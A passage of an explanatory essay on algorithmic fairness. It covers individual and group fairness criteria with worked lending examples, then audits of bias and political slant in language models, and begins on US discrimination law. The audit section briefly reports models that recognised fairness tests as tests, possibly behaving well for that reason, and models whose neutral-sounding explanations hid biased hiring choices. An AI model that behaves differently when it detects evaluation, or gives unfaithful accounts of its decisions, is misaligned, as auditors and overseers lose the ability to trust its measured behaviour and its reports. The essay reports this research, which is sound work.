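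The lender could use a lottery instead. Suppose a similarity metric treats all good borrowers as alike and all defaulters as alike. Individual fairness then requires the lender to give every good borrower the same chance of a loan, r, and every defaulter the same chance, q. Group A can expect 60r + 40q loans and group B 40r + 60q, which are equal only if r = q. To satisfy both individual and group fairness while making 100 loans, the lender must therefore give everyone a 50 per cent chance and cannot use its predictions of who will repay.

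### Wrongs that one criterion misses

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness partly because demographic parity allows outcomes they considered "blatantly unfair" to individuals. A lender could satisfy parity while approving a minority's worst risks in order to discredit the group, but parity can also allow unfair outcomes without malice. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while everyone else does the reverse. A firm that doesn't know this might recruit the same share of each group from among finance students. It would achieve parity but miss the minority's most talented students because it ignored group membership.

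An advertiser could also show a product to equal shares of the minority and the majority, but choose minority members who probably want it and majority members who almost certainly don't. Most people who clicked would then belong to the minority, so a click would reveal a person's group. Dwork and colleagues mention a similar practice in hiring, where some firms apparently interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but take less care to invite the best ones.

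Individual fairness can permit disparities between groups that demographic parity would forbid. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which one person in ten belongs to a minority, and a metric that splits people by credit score into two clusters that are far apart. Out of 1,000 people, the low-score cluster contains 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 others. A lender may show the two clusters different advertisements, because individual fairness barely limits how differently it treats people who are far apart. A hostile message shown only to the low-score cluster can drive away 90 per cent of the minority and only 10 per cent of everyone else, while the lender still treats similar people similarly.

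### How far apart the groups are

Dwork and colleagues also worked out how far a rule that satisfies their condition can depart from demographic parity. The limit depends on the earthmover distance between the groups, also called the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each group's scores as piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one group's piles into the other's.

Take the lender's original scores and the same metric as before, the difference between two scores divided by 100.

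| Score | Group A | Group B | Extra people in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 30 | 65 | −35 |

To make A look like B, we would have to move 20 people from 90 to 20, a distance of 0.7 each, and 15 people from 60 to 20, a distance of 0.4 each. The total is 14 + 6 = 20, or 0.2 per person in the group.

By the theorem, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in approval rates that any individually fair rule can produce equals the earthmover distance, which here is 20 percentage points. The most profitable lottery under this metric, described earlier, reaches this limit by approving 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

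The earthmover distance between groups A and B is the average distance within pairs when each person in A is matched with someone in B to make that average as small as possible. Individual fairness limits the difference between two people's chances to the distance between them, so the gap between the groups' average chances can't exceed the earthmover distance. The rest of the proof uses linear programming to show that some individually fair rule always reaches this limit.

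When two groups are close, individual fairness guarantees near-parity without a separate group rule. Suppose group C has 38 people at 90, 30 at 60 and 32 at 20. We could turn A into C by moving two people from 90 to 20, so the earthmover distance is 0.014. An individually fair rule must therefore approve A and C at rates within 1.4 percentage points of each other, whatever the lender wants.

Distant groups can have both kinds of fairness, although Wu and colleagues describe the theorem as ruling this out. A rule could produce a gap as large as the earthmover distance, but it doesn't have to. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies both requirements. So does a rule that approves 70 per cent of applicants who score 90, 40 per cent of those who score 60 and 57 per cent of those who score 20, since it approves 57 per cent of each group. But this rule gives likely defaulters a better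 chance than people who score 60. If the lender may use only the score and may never give lower-scoring applicants a better chance than higher-scoring ones, it can achieve parity between A and B only by giving everyone the same chance.

When society wants parity between groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which still requires similar treatment of similar people within each group but relaxes the requirement between groups. An algorithm matches each member of the disadvantaged group to a range of people in the other group, keeping the distances short while covering the other group evenly. It then finds the best individually fair rule for the other group and gives each disadvantaged person the average chance of approval of the people matched to her. The groups' approval rates are then nearly equal. A refused applicant from the other group may still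 be similar to a disadvantaged person who had a better chance, but the method limits the average size of such differences.

### Measured trade-offs

Zhou (2022), in *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness*, measured the trade-off on Adult, a widely used dataset that records people's age, education, weekly working hours, capital gains and losses, and whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Zhou deleted sex from the data, then used a program called a disparate impact remover to shift men's and women's other features towards each other, at 21 settings from no change to the maximum. At each setting, Zhou trained a new model to predict who was a high earner and measured the gap between the shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners. Zhou also measured each model's "consistency", which is 1 when everyone gets the same prediction as the people whose features, apart from sex,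 are most like theirs.

Consistency fell gradually as the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap closed at a setting of about 0.6. When Zhou repeated the experiment with race, parity and consistency again moved in opposite directions, though less smoothly.

To find out when the trade-off occurs, Zhou also simulated datasets of 20,000 people. In some, the two groups had different averages on one feature. In others, the averages were the same, but one group's values were more spread out. The table gives approximate results for datasets in which the earthmover distance between the groups, calculated by an approximate method, was 0.2.

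| What differed between the groups | Consistency before forcing parity | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|
| Average of one feature | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Spread of the same feature | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| Average of another feature | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Spread of that other feature | 0.92 | 0.95 |

In simulations, forcing parity reduced consistency when the groups' features had different averages but raised it when they differed only in spread. Consistency rose in all 1,000 simulated datasets of the second kind. Wu and colleagues mistakenly present these simulation results as findings about the Adult data. In the three real datasets that Zhou examined, the groups mostly differed in their averages, so forcing parity probably reduces consistency more often than it raises it.

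Consistency is a crude measure of individual fairness, because a model that refused everyone would score a perfect 1. The measure also assumes that a man and a woman with the same recorded features are alike. Someone might reject that assumption if women work shorter paid hours because they do more unpaid care, and would then see some of the fall in consistency as a correction.

In a February 2026 review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues conclude that individual and group fairness are mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases. Their main argument is that if a model's predictions differ between groups, making them equal means giving different results to two people who had the same prediction but belong to different groups. This violates individual fairness only if the two people are alike under the similarity metric, and they may not be if the metric takes group membership into account.

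The review catalogues methods for balancing the two kinds of fairness but does not pool their measurements, so it can't be used to estimate how large the trade-off usually is. The evidence also relies heavily on a few datasets. Of the 16 works in the review's tables, nine used the Adult data, nine used a set of German credit records and eight used COMPAS. Only nine of the 16 had public code.

### Different assumptions about why groups differ

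Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. People tend to choose group measures when they think a difference between groups is unjust, and individual measures when they think it reflects people's own choices. But either belief can support either kind of measure.

His main example is a college where applicants from one group have lower scores on the SAT admissions test and are less likely to graduate. Suppose the admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers this group's scores by an average of 100 points. It could admit the same share of applicants from each group, or it could keep an individual measure but treat an applicant from the disadvantaged group who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group who scored 1600. If the panel instead concludes that the other group scored higher because its members studied harder, it could compare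 individuals by their raw scores or require calibration within groups.

| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust circumstances | Metric that adjusts for group | Demographic parity |
| Personal choices | Metric that uses raw scores | Calibration within groups |

The familiar conflict is between individual fairness based on raw scores and demographic parity, a group measure. But an individual metric that adjusts those scores can conflict with calibration, another group measure, and in that case the individual metric is the one that helps the disadvantaged group. Two group measures can conflict for the same reason, as they did in the debate over COMPAS.

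Binns makes the same point about lending. In the German credit records, women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to have a favourable label. He imagines a bank that investigates such a gap and finds that its clerks gave men more time to repay, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. The bank could apply a group measure by reweighting its data to bring approval rates together, or an individual measure by adjusting women's records before comparing them with men's. Under either policy, a man might complain that he lost a loan to a less qualified woman.

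Binns argues that the moral principles behind the measures are also compatible. Individual fairness seems to express consistency, while group fairness seems to express equality. But luck egalitarians, who think that nobody should be worse off through bad luck, could use an individual metric to pursue equality. For example, the metric could rate an applicant who took an exam in her second language above one who got the same mark in his first language.

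Legal philosophers use the term "individualised justice" for the principle that we should judge people on their own qualities and not by generalising from others. Binns traces it to Aristotle's remark that it is impossible to speak rightly about some human matters in general terms. Individual fairness doesn't satisfy this principle either, though someone might argue that it rests on it. Suppose two borrowers each missed a payment, one because she was in hospital and the other because he forgot. If the lender's data don't include the reason, the two will count as alike under any similarity metric based on those data, and the lender will judge both by what happened with earlier borrowers who missed a payment.

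For this reason, Binns regards individual fairness as a kind of group fairness in which each group consists of people with the same features. Eva also thinks it is close to a group criterion, though for different reasons. To give the woman who was in hospital individualised justice, the lender would need someone who could hear her explanation and decide whether it mattered. Binns suggests that if we want this kind of justice, we should perhaps reconsider whether to use machine learning for such decisions.

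### What the data measure

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, had already expressed similar assumptions mathematically. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the data it has. A college might care about perseverance, for example, but have only applicants' answers to a survey. It must then assume something about how the two are related, and they describe two common worldviews:

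- "What you see is what you get": the distances between people in the data are nearly the same as the true distances.
- "We're all equal": the true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large difference in the data comes from somewhere else.

Some people hold the second view as a factual belief. Others accept that the groups differ now but think decisions should ignore the difference, because it results from things people couldn't control, such as the quality of their local school. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

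Friedler and colleagues prove that if the data describe people accurately ("what you see is what you get"), a rule that treats people with similar data similarly will also treat truly similar people similarly. If the data misstate the distances between people by at most 0.01, this guarantee weakens by at most 0.01. They also prove that if the groups do not truly differ ("we're all equal"), a rule that gives every group the same pattern of decisions will not discriminate between groups. This second guarantee can fail if the groups do differ. Suppose one group is better qualified and a biased test exaggerates its lead. Equal admission rates would be unfair to that group, because some of its members would lose places to less skilled people.

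Usually nobody can check which worldview is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of arrest records, which can make one group look more likely to reoffend than another that behaves identically. A court that trusted the records might give members of the first group unjustifiably longer sentences. But the court can't measure true reoffending, so it has to assume one of the worldviews.

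Friedler and colleagues connect these worldviews to the difference between individual and group fairness, although Binns writes that they did not. They pair individual measures with "what you see is what you get" and group measures with "we're all equal". This pairing depends on their assumption that an individual measure compares people using the data as they stand. The adjusted metric that Binns describes does not rely on that assumption.

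Both worldviews may also be false. Suppose the two groups of loan applicants truly differ by 10 points and biased records add another 10. The raw scores would show a 20-point difference, and demographic parity would ignore the 10 points that are real.

Whether individual and group fairness conflict also depends on what the decision-maker wants to measure. The lender's scores accurately predict who will repay in both groups, but they may be badly wrong about who would have repaid in a society without discrimination. Collecting more data about repayment would not settle which of the two the lender should measure.

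### Whether the conflict moves into the metric

A student who scored 1550 might lose his place to someone from the disadvantaged group who scored 1500. The college has followed its own metric, but he can object that adversity lowers scores by 30 points, not the 100 the college assumes. Binns accepts that such a student could still dispute the college's assumptions. The conflict is therefore now about what the metric should assume. That is still useful, because the college has to state a figure and defend it.

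Adjusting the metric may not produce parity either. If the lender adds 20 points to every score in group B, both groups average 60, but B's scores are now 110, 80 and 40, and the earthmover distance is still 0.2. Suppose the lender gives people with adjusted scores of 40 or less no chance of a loan, and each point above 40 adds one percentage point to a person's chance, up to 50 per cent. This rule is individually fair under the adjusted metric, yet it approves 26 per cent of group A and 16 per cent of group B. Adding the same number of points to everyone in B can't compensate for so many of them being in the lowest band.

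To guarantee parity, the lender could match people by rank. Dwork and colleagues propose something similar, which is to treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group. The top 40 people in group A all score 90, while the top 40 in B would be the 20 who score 90, the 15 who score 60 and five of the 65 who score 20. Nothing distinguishes those five from the other 60, so the lender would have to pick them at random or give all 65 a slightly better chance of a loan.

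Suppose everyone agrees that the ten defaulters whom the lender with perfect foresight approves in group B will default only because discrimination has left them poor. They are then like borrowers who will repay in everything for which they are responsible. But lending to them would have different consequences, since a default would cost the lender money and damage their credit. Both facts are relevant, and even though no one disputes them, someone still has to decide how much weight the metric should give to each.

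Binns is therefore right that the conflict is not between caring about individuals and caring about groups. But stating all the assumptions doesn't always remove the conflict, because a lender may have good reason both to make up for an injustice and to avoid loans that people can't repay.

### Checking many subgroups

Some researchers look for a middle position by applying group criteria to many overlapping groups. The table shows why two or three groups may not be enough. It gives the number of people a rule approves in each of four combinations of race and sex.

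| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| White | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| Total | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

A rule can approve half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women and no white men. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2017.

There are too many combinations of traits to check one by one, so Kearns and colleagues search for the worst-treated subgroup with a learning algorithm, which they call the auditor. It measures a violation as the subgroup's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. For Black women in the table, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The method trains a fair system by making the auditor compete with a second algorithm, the learner:

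1. The learner proposes an accurate decision rule.
2. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. It does this by trying to predict the rule's decisions from protected attributes alone, since any formula that predicts them well describes a subgroup that the rule treats differently.
3. The learner trains a new rule, with a penalty for treating that subgroup differently.
4. They repeat these steps many times. The final system decides each case by choosing at random among the rules the learner has proposed.

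If both algorithms always found the best answer, this process would take a manageable number of rounds to approach the most accurate system that keeps every violation below a chosen limit. But finding the worst subgroup can be too hard for any known algorithm, so in practice the auditor uses shortcuts that may miss it. Wu and colleagues add that it is unclear when to stop dividing people into smaller subgroups.

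Multiplying a subgroup's disparity by its size keeps the auditor from reacting to chance differences among a few people, but it also leaves small subgroups with little protection. With a limit of 0.01 and an overall approval rate of 50 per cent, a lender could refuse everyone in a subgroup that makes up 2 per cent of applicants.

Subgroup checks would catch an advertiser that shows a product to the wrong part of the majority, provided the auditor can identify the people it targeted. They don't help good borrowers whom a lender with perfect foresight refuses in order to equalise approval rates between groups. Equalising those rates across more groups with different base rates would tend to create more such refusals.

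Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proposed in 2017, applies the same idea to scores instead of decisions. It requires scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, for every group in a large collection. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any set of scores.
2. Find a group in the collection whose members with a particular score have an average outcome that differs from that score by more than the tolerance.
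3. Raise or lower those members' scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

In Hu's example, everyone starts with a score of 80 per cent. Suppose the collection of groups contains both sexes, both races and both ages, and the tolerance is 5 points. The predicted outcome occurs for 67.5 per cent of women and 92.5 per cent of men, so the algorithm lowers women's scores to 67.5 and raises men's to 92.5. It then checks every group again at the new scores. The true rate is 70 per cent for Black women and 65 per cent for white women, both within 5 points of their score. All the other differences are also within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops. Emily, the white woman aged 20, now has a score of 67.5 instead of 80, which is much closer to the 70 per cent rate among people of her race, sex and age.

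The process always ends because each correction makes the scores more accurate. Correcting the women's scores, for example, lowers the average squared error by half the square of 0.125, or about 0.008. The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so if each correction changes the scores of at least 1 per cent of people by at least 5 points, there can be no more than 40,000 corrections. Forcing demographic parity, by contrast, usually makes a system less accurate.

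Multicalibration does not determine how to use the scores or resolve the conflicts among group criteria. The algorithm also needs a lot of data, because repeated corrections based on the same records may fit chance patterns. It corrects scores only towards recorded outcomes, so a multicalibrated score that predicts arrests would still exaggerate the criminality of any group that police arrest more readily.

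## Bias and fairness in language models

The lender's model makes one kind of decision about one set of applicants, and the lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid. A language model replies to whatever people type, so it may help one person write a résumé and make up a story for another. Nobody can calculate an approval rate or a false positive rate for most of these tasks, because they have no yes-or-no decision, no fixed population and no later outcome that shows whether a reply was right.

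Researchers distinguish allocative harm, in which people lose a job, a loan or another opportunity because of who they are, from representational harm, in which a system depicts a group unfairly. A chatbot can cause representational harm without denying anyone a job, for example if its stories nearly always make the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. The objection is to the pattern across stories, since a single story with a male doctor and a female nurse need not be unfair.

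Ghosh and Wilson list five types of representational harm:

- stereotyping;
- disparagement, which presents some groups as worth less than others;
- dehumanisation;
- erasure, which leaves a group out; and
- poorer quality of service for some groups.

The last of these doesn't fit the category well, because people who get worse medical advice from a chatbot lose something whether or not it depicts them unfairly. Unfair depictions can also lead to losses of this kind. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that the name on a résumé can subtly change how a model's summary frames the candidate, and that these differences make later hiring decisions less stable.

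### Why nobody can guarantee fairness in general

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no developer can make a general-purpose language model fair by any of the established criteria.

Fairness through unawareness would mean removing protected attributes from the training text, where they appear throughout. For example, a sentence might say that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without the country, a reader can't tell why the trip was easy or guess that she went to Brazil. Models can also infer a writer's age, sex and location from ordinary Reddit posts, so deleting explicit mentions wouldn't be enough.

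Testing group fairness criteria requires a specific population. A court can check its risk scores on local defendants, but a language model has no such target population, and Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that no useful model can be fair on every population to which someone might apply it. Individual fairness would require a similarity metric for every task, and it is hard to agree on one even for lending. Counterfactual fairness would require a causal model for every task.

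Another approach is to remove all information about a protected attribute from a model's internal representation of a person. This might suit a lending decision, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, and someone writing an email about sexism at work needs a model that represents gender.

Search engines also raise the question of fairness to the people who produce information. If a user asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, a fair system might give each shop a reasonable chance of appearing. But if a user asks how to roast coffee beans, a language model can answer from other people's websites without sending them any visitors. Because none of the websites gets any exposure, the system trivially meets a standard of equal exposure.

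A system can be unfair to a group even when each of its parts is fair. Suppose applicants must pass two models, one that screens résumés and another that scores interviews, and each model passes half the men and half the women. If both pass the same men but opposite halves of the women, half the men get through and no women do.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is informal, and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy each criterion. They also go too far in saying that real systems can't meet several group criteria even approximately, since Bell and colleagues found datasets in which some selections do. The argument does show that nobody can certify a language model as fair for every use. The same is true of a spreadsheet, but a bank can still check the decisions it makes with either tool.

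Most of the fairness criteria apply again once a language model has a fixed task. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) note in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* that equalized odds and demographic parity apply without modification when a language model is used for classification. If the imaginary lender used a language model to approve or refuse applicants, it could fill in the same two-by-two tables as before, but it would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

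### Changing only the name

The most common test for bias in a language model is to give it two requests that are identical except for the name, such as Emily or Lakisha, and compare the replies. This requires no record of outcomes. It applies a narrow version of counterfactual fairness, in which only the protected attribute changes. The method comes from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, fictitious job applications with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than identical applications with Black-sounding names.

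Names are imperfect signals because they can also suggest class or age. The test also misses proxies elsewhere in the application, such as employment gaps among women who took time off to raise children.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an early large study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to OpenAI's own models. They studied fairness to the person using the chatbot rather than to someone the system judges. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers could replay the opening message of a real chat as if it came from Mary or from John. They then used a second language model to assess whether the difference between the replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor.

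Replies vary even when the name stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. If 3 per cent of pairs fitted a stereotype and 2 per cent reversed it, the net rate would be 1 per cent. Across ordinary English requests, the rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent. Story-writing produced the most stereotypes, with a rate above 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. Every other model stayed below 1 per cent on all 66 tasks. Replies were about equally accurate and clear for men and women.

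The figures for race are less reliable, because human raters agreed less closely with the judging model about racial stereotypes than about gender. The study also couldn't detect bias based on how people write, since both versions of each request used the same words.

### Audits of hiring decisions

Researchers have tested language models most thoroughly in hiring, where the model has a fixed task. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite fictitious candidates to a telephone interview for real American jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether they had a distinctively Black or White name. A similar test compared men with women.

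The table gives results for six of the models. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours White or male candidates. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap | Black–White pairs in which only one candidate was invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
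| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates slightly more than human recruiters had in the field experiment that inspired the test. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black candidates. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, though they tested only one model from the older generation.

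The last column shows differences in individual treatment that the gaps do not capture. GPT-5.4 mini invited only the White candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black candidate in 904. These nearly cancel out, so the model looks fair by a group measure. But it treated two identically qualified people differently in about one pair in 14, more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Some of this may be noise, since a model can change its answer when it receives the same prompt twice, but random differences can still be unfair to the candidate who is rejected.

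Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for the cause by testing 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates, whose résumés explicitly stated their sex, race and disability status. Among the 20 models that had been through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, being a woman raised a candidate's odds of selection by 13 per cent, being Black raised them by 8 per cent, and having a disability lowered them by 6 per cent. With odds 13 per cent higher, a woman would be chosen over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100.

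In ten comparisons of a model before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold and the disability penalty grew two and a half times, which suggests that post-training causes much of the effect. However, the models chose almost at random before post-training, and afterward they also gave qualifications about 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight. Relative to qualifications, sex and race became only slightly more important, and disability became less important.

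The researchers suggest that disabled candidates fare worst partly because developers' training data contain less about them. The safety data for Olmo 3, a model with public training data, had 34 per cent fewer conversations advocating equality for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent fewer than for race. Even so, the models penalised disability far less than human employers did in earlier experiments, where disabled applicants received 41 per cent fewer positive responses.

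Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair. Someone who thinks employers should compensate for past discrimination might welcome the newer pattern, but an employer that wants such a policy should choose it openly rather than get it by accident from its software.

Models that show little bias in simple tests can show more in realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used prompts that warned against bias and found almost none. When they added ordinary details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names didn't solve the problem, because models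 also responded to membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. The models' explanations of their decisions sounded neutral.

Instead of adding more warnings, Karvonen and Marks altered the models' internal calculations:

1. They recorded a model's average internal activity for text about each of two groups, such as Black and White people.
2. They took the difference between the averages as the direction in which the model represents race.
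3. While the model judged a candidate, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

This usually cut the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5, with little loss of general ability. It requires access to a model's internal workings, which employers don't have when they use a commercial model over the internet.

More recent models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the invitation rates of Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. When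 the models rated applicants from 1 to 5, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher, which may reflect a slight preference or chance.

The models may have behaved well because the test was easy to recognize. When they ranked four copies of one application under different names, they tied all four every time, and later described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then described the request as a test unprompted only 2 per cent of the time, and still showed no significant preference by race. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic trait. But the prompts were short and mostly had the models answer without reasoning first, so the result doesn't show how these models would respond to the details that exposed bias in older models.

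The answer also depends on what the model has to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Male versions received estimates 1 to 3 per cent higher. GPT-4o mini, which favoured women in the interview test by Gao and colleagues, estimated $899 more for men when it acted as an ordinary recruiter. But besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". A smaller test separated these effects. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

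### When equal treatment is the mistake

Name-swap tests count a model as fair if it gives the same answer whichever name is used. Applying that idea everywhere can cause errors, as in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a model that makes such errors has failed to recognise when differences between groups matter. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

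Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are about facts and law. One question is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, may restrict it to Presbyterians, or may not consider religion at all. The correct answer is Reform Jews, because American law makes an exception here. The other four sets are about values. One question is whether it would be more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair or a man with a new briefcase had failed to understand a discussion.

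The researchers calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of the correct picks and the times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 60 per cent, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75 per cent. A model that always recommends equal treatment scores zero on difference awareness.

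The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95 per cent on popular fairness tests, but rarely reached 75 per cent on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair.

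The factual questions provide the stronger evidence, because a model that gets the law wrong has made a mistake under any view of fairness. The questions about values depend on contested answers. In one set, greater efforts to recruit an underrepresented racial group count as correct, which an opponent of affirmative action would reject. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this and suggest that people use only the sets that match their own values.

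Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four question sets about values. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. So before each model answered a question, they had it decide whether the groups called for different treatment. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

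The models' judgement remained unreliable. Half the questions in each set call for different treatment, but GPT-5.6 Luna classified 97 per cent of the questions on affirmative action as calling for it and only 11 per cent of those on cultural appropriation. In two of the four sets, giving models the correct answer to the first step hardly changed their final answers. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they may do better when they can reason at length.

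### Political slant

Some people saw Gemini's pictures as evidence of political bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cited such pictures and set two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to favour ideological dogmas, among which the order includes diversity, equity and inclusion. The order also prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model, so intent matters more in its definition of bias than in most researchers' definitions.

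The government has since been turning these principles into purchasing rules. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA, describes draft contract terms that would require suppliers to show that their systems comply and to submit to government tests. Suppliers could also lose the contract. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two principles.

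Developers have mostly defined political bias by how a model treats its users and their arguments. In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI looks for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and dismissing the user's view. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checks whether the model helps both equally well. This method is much like a name-swap test, except that it varies the user's politics instead of the name.

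The Washington Post asked chatbots about roughly 29 sensitive issues and classified the arguments in their replies. According to SUN MEDIA, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost every question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43 per cent of the time and arguments from both sides 47 per cent of the time, but never gave only right-leaning arguments.

The same model could pass Anthropic's test and look biased in the Post's. It might write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, yet give only the arguments in favour when someone asks what the government should do. Anthropic's test measures whether the model serves people of different views equally, while the Post's measures which views it passes on. A government worried about slanted advice to its staff has reason to care about the Post's test.

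However, a count of left-leaning and right-leaning answers can't prove bias on its own. If someone asks whether people are warming the climate, or whether approved genetically modified foods are dangerous to eat, a reply that gives both sides equal weight is neutral but misleading. Truth-seeking and neutrality conflict in such cases, much as accuracy and equal treatment did in Gemini's pictures. A developer can defend a one-sided answer to a factual question by pointing to the evidence, but that defence is much weaker when the question is mainly about values, such as whether abortion should be legal.

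The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that the draft contract terms rely on vague standards. It also argues that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate, so the rules should require only commercially reasonable efforts. The complaint about vagueness is serious, because a supplier could lose a contract over a standard it had no way to check in advance. Probabilistic answers are a good reason not to demand perfection, but the government could still publish a set of questions and a maximum rate of slanted or false answers.

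## How discrimination law treats intent, effect, individuals and groups

To sue the lender for discrimination, a borrower it refuses has to show disparate treatment or disparate impact, the two kinds that American law recognises. Failing equalized odds or the Lipschitz condition is not enough by itself. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and it requires intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Courts have not required intent for disparate impact since 1971, but the federal government now argues that unequal effects should count only as evidence of likely intent.

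Judges developed both ideas mainly in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

### When accuracy is no defence

Intent in this sense doesn't require hostility. In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay about 15 per cent more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average and so collect more. The prediction was correct for each sex as a group. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal because Title VII protects "any individual", and many women die younger than the average man.

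An employer would face the same objection if it gave a model each applicant's sex or race to make the predictions more accurate. American employers therefore can't simply adopt Hellman's remedy of using race to predict more accurately for everyone.

### Unequal effects without intent

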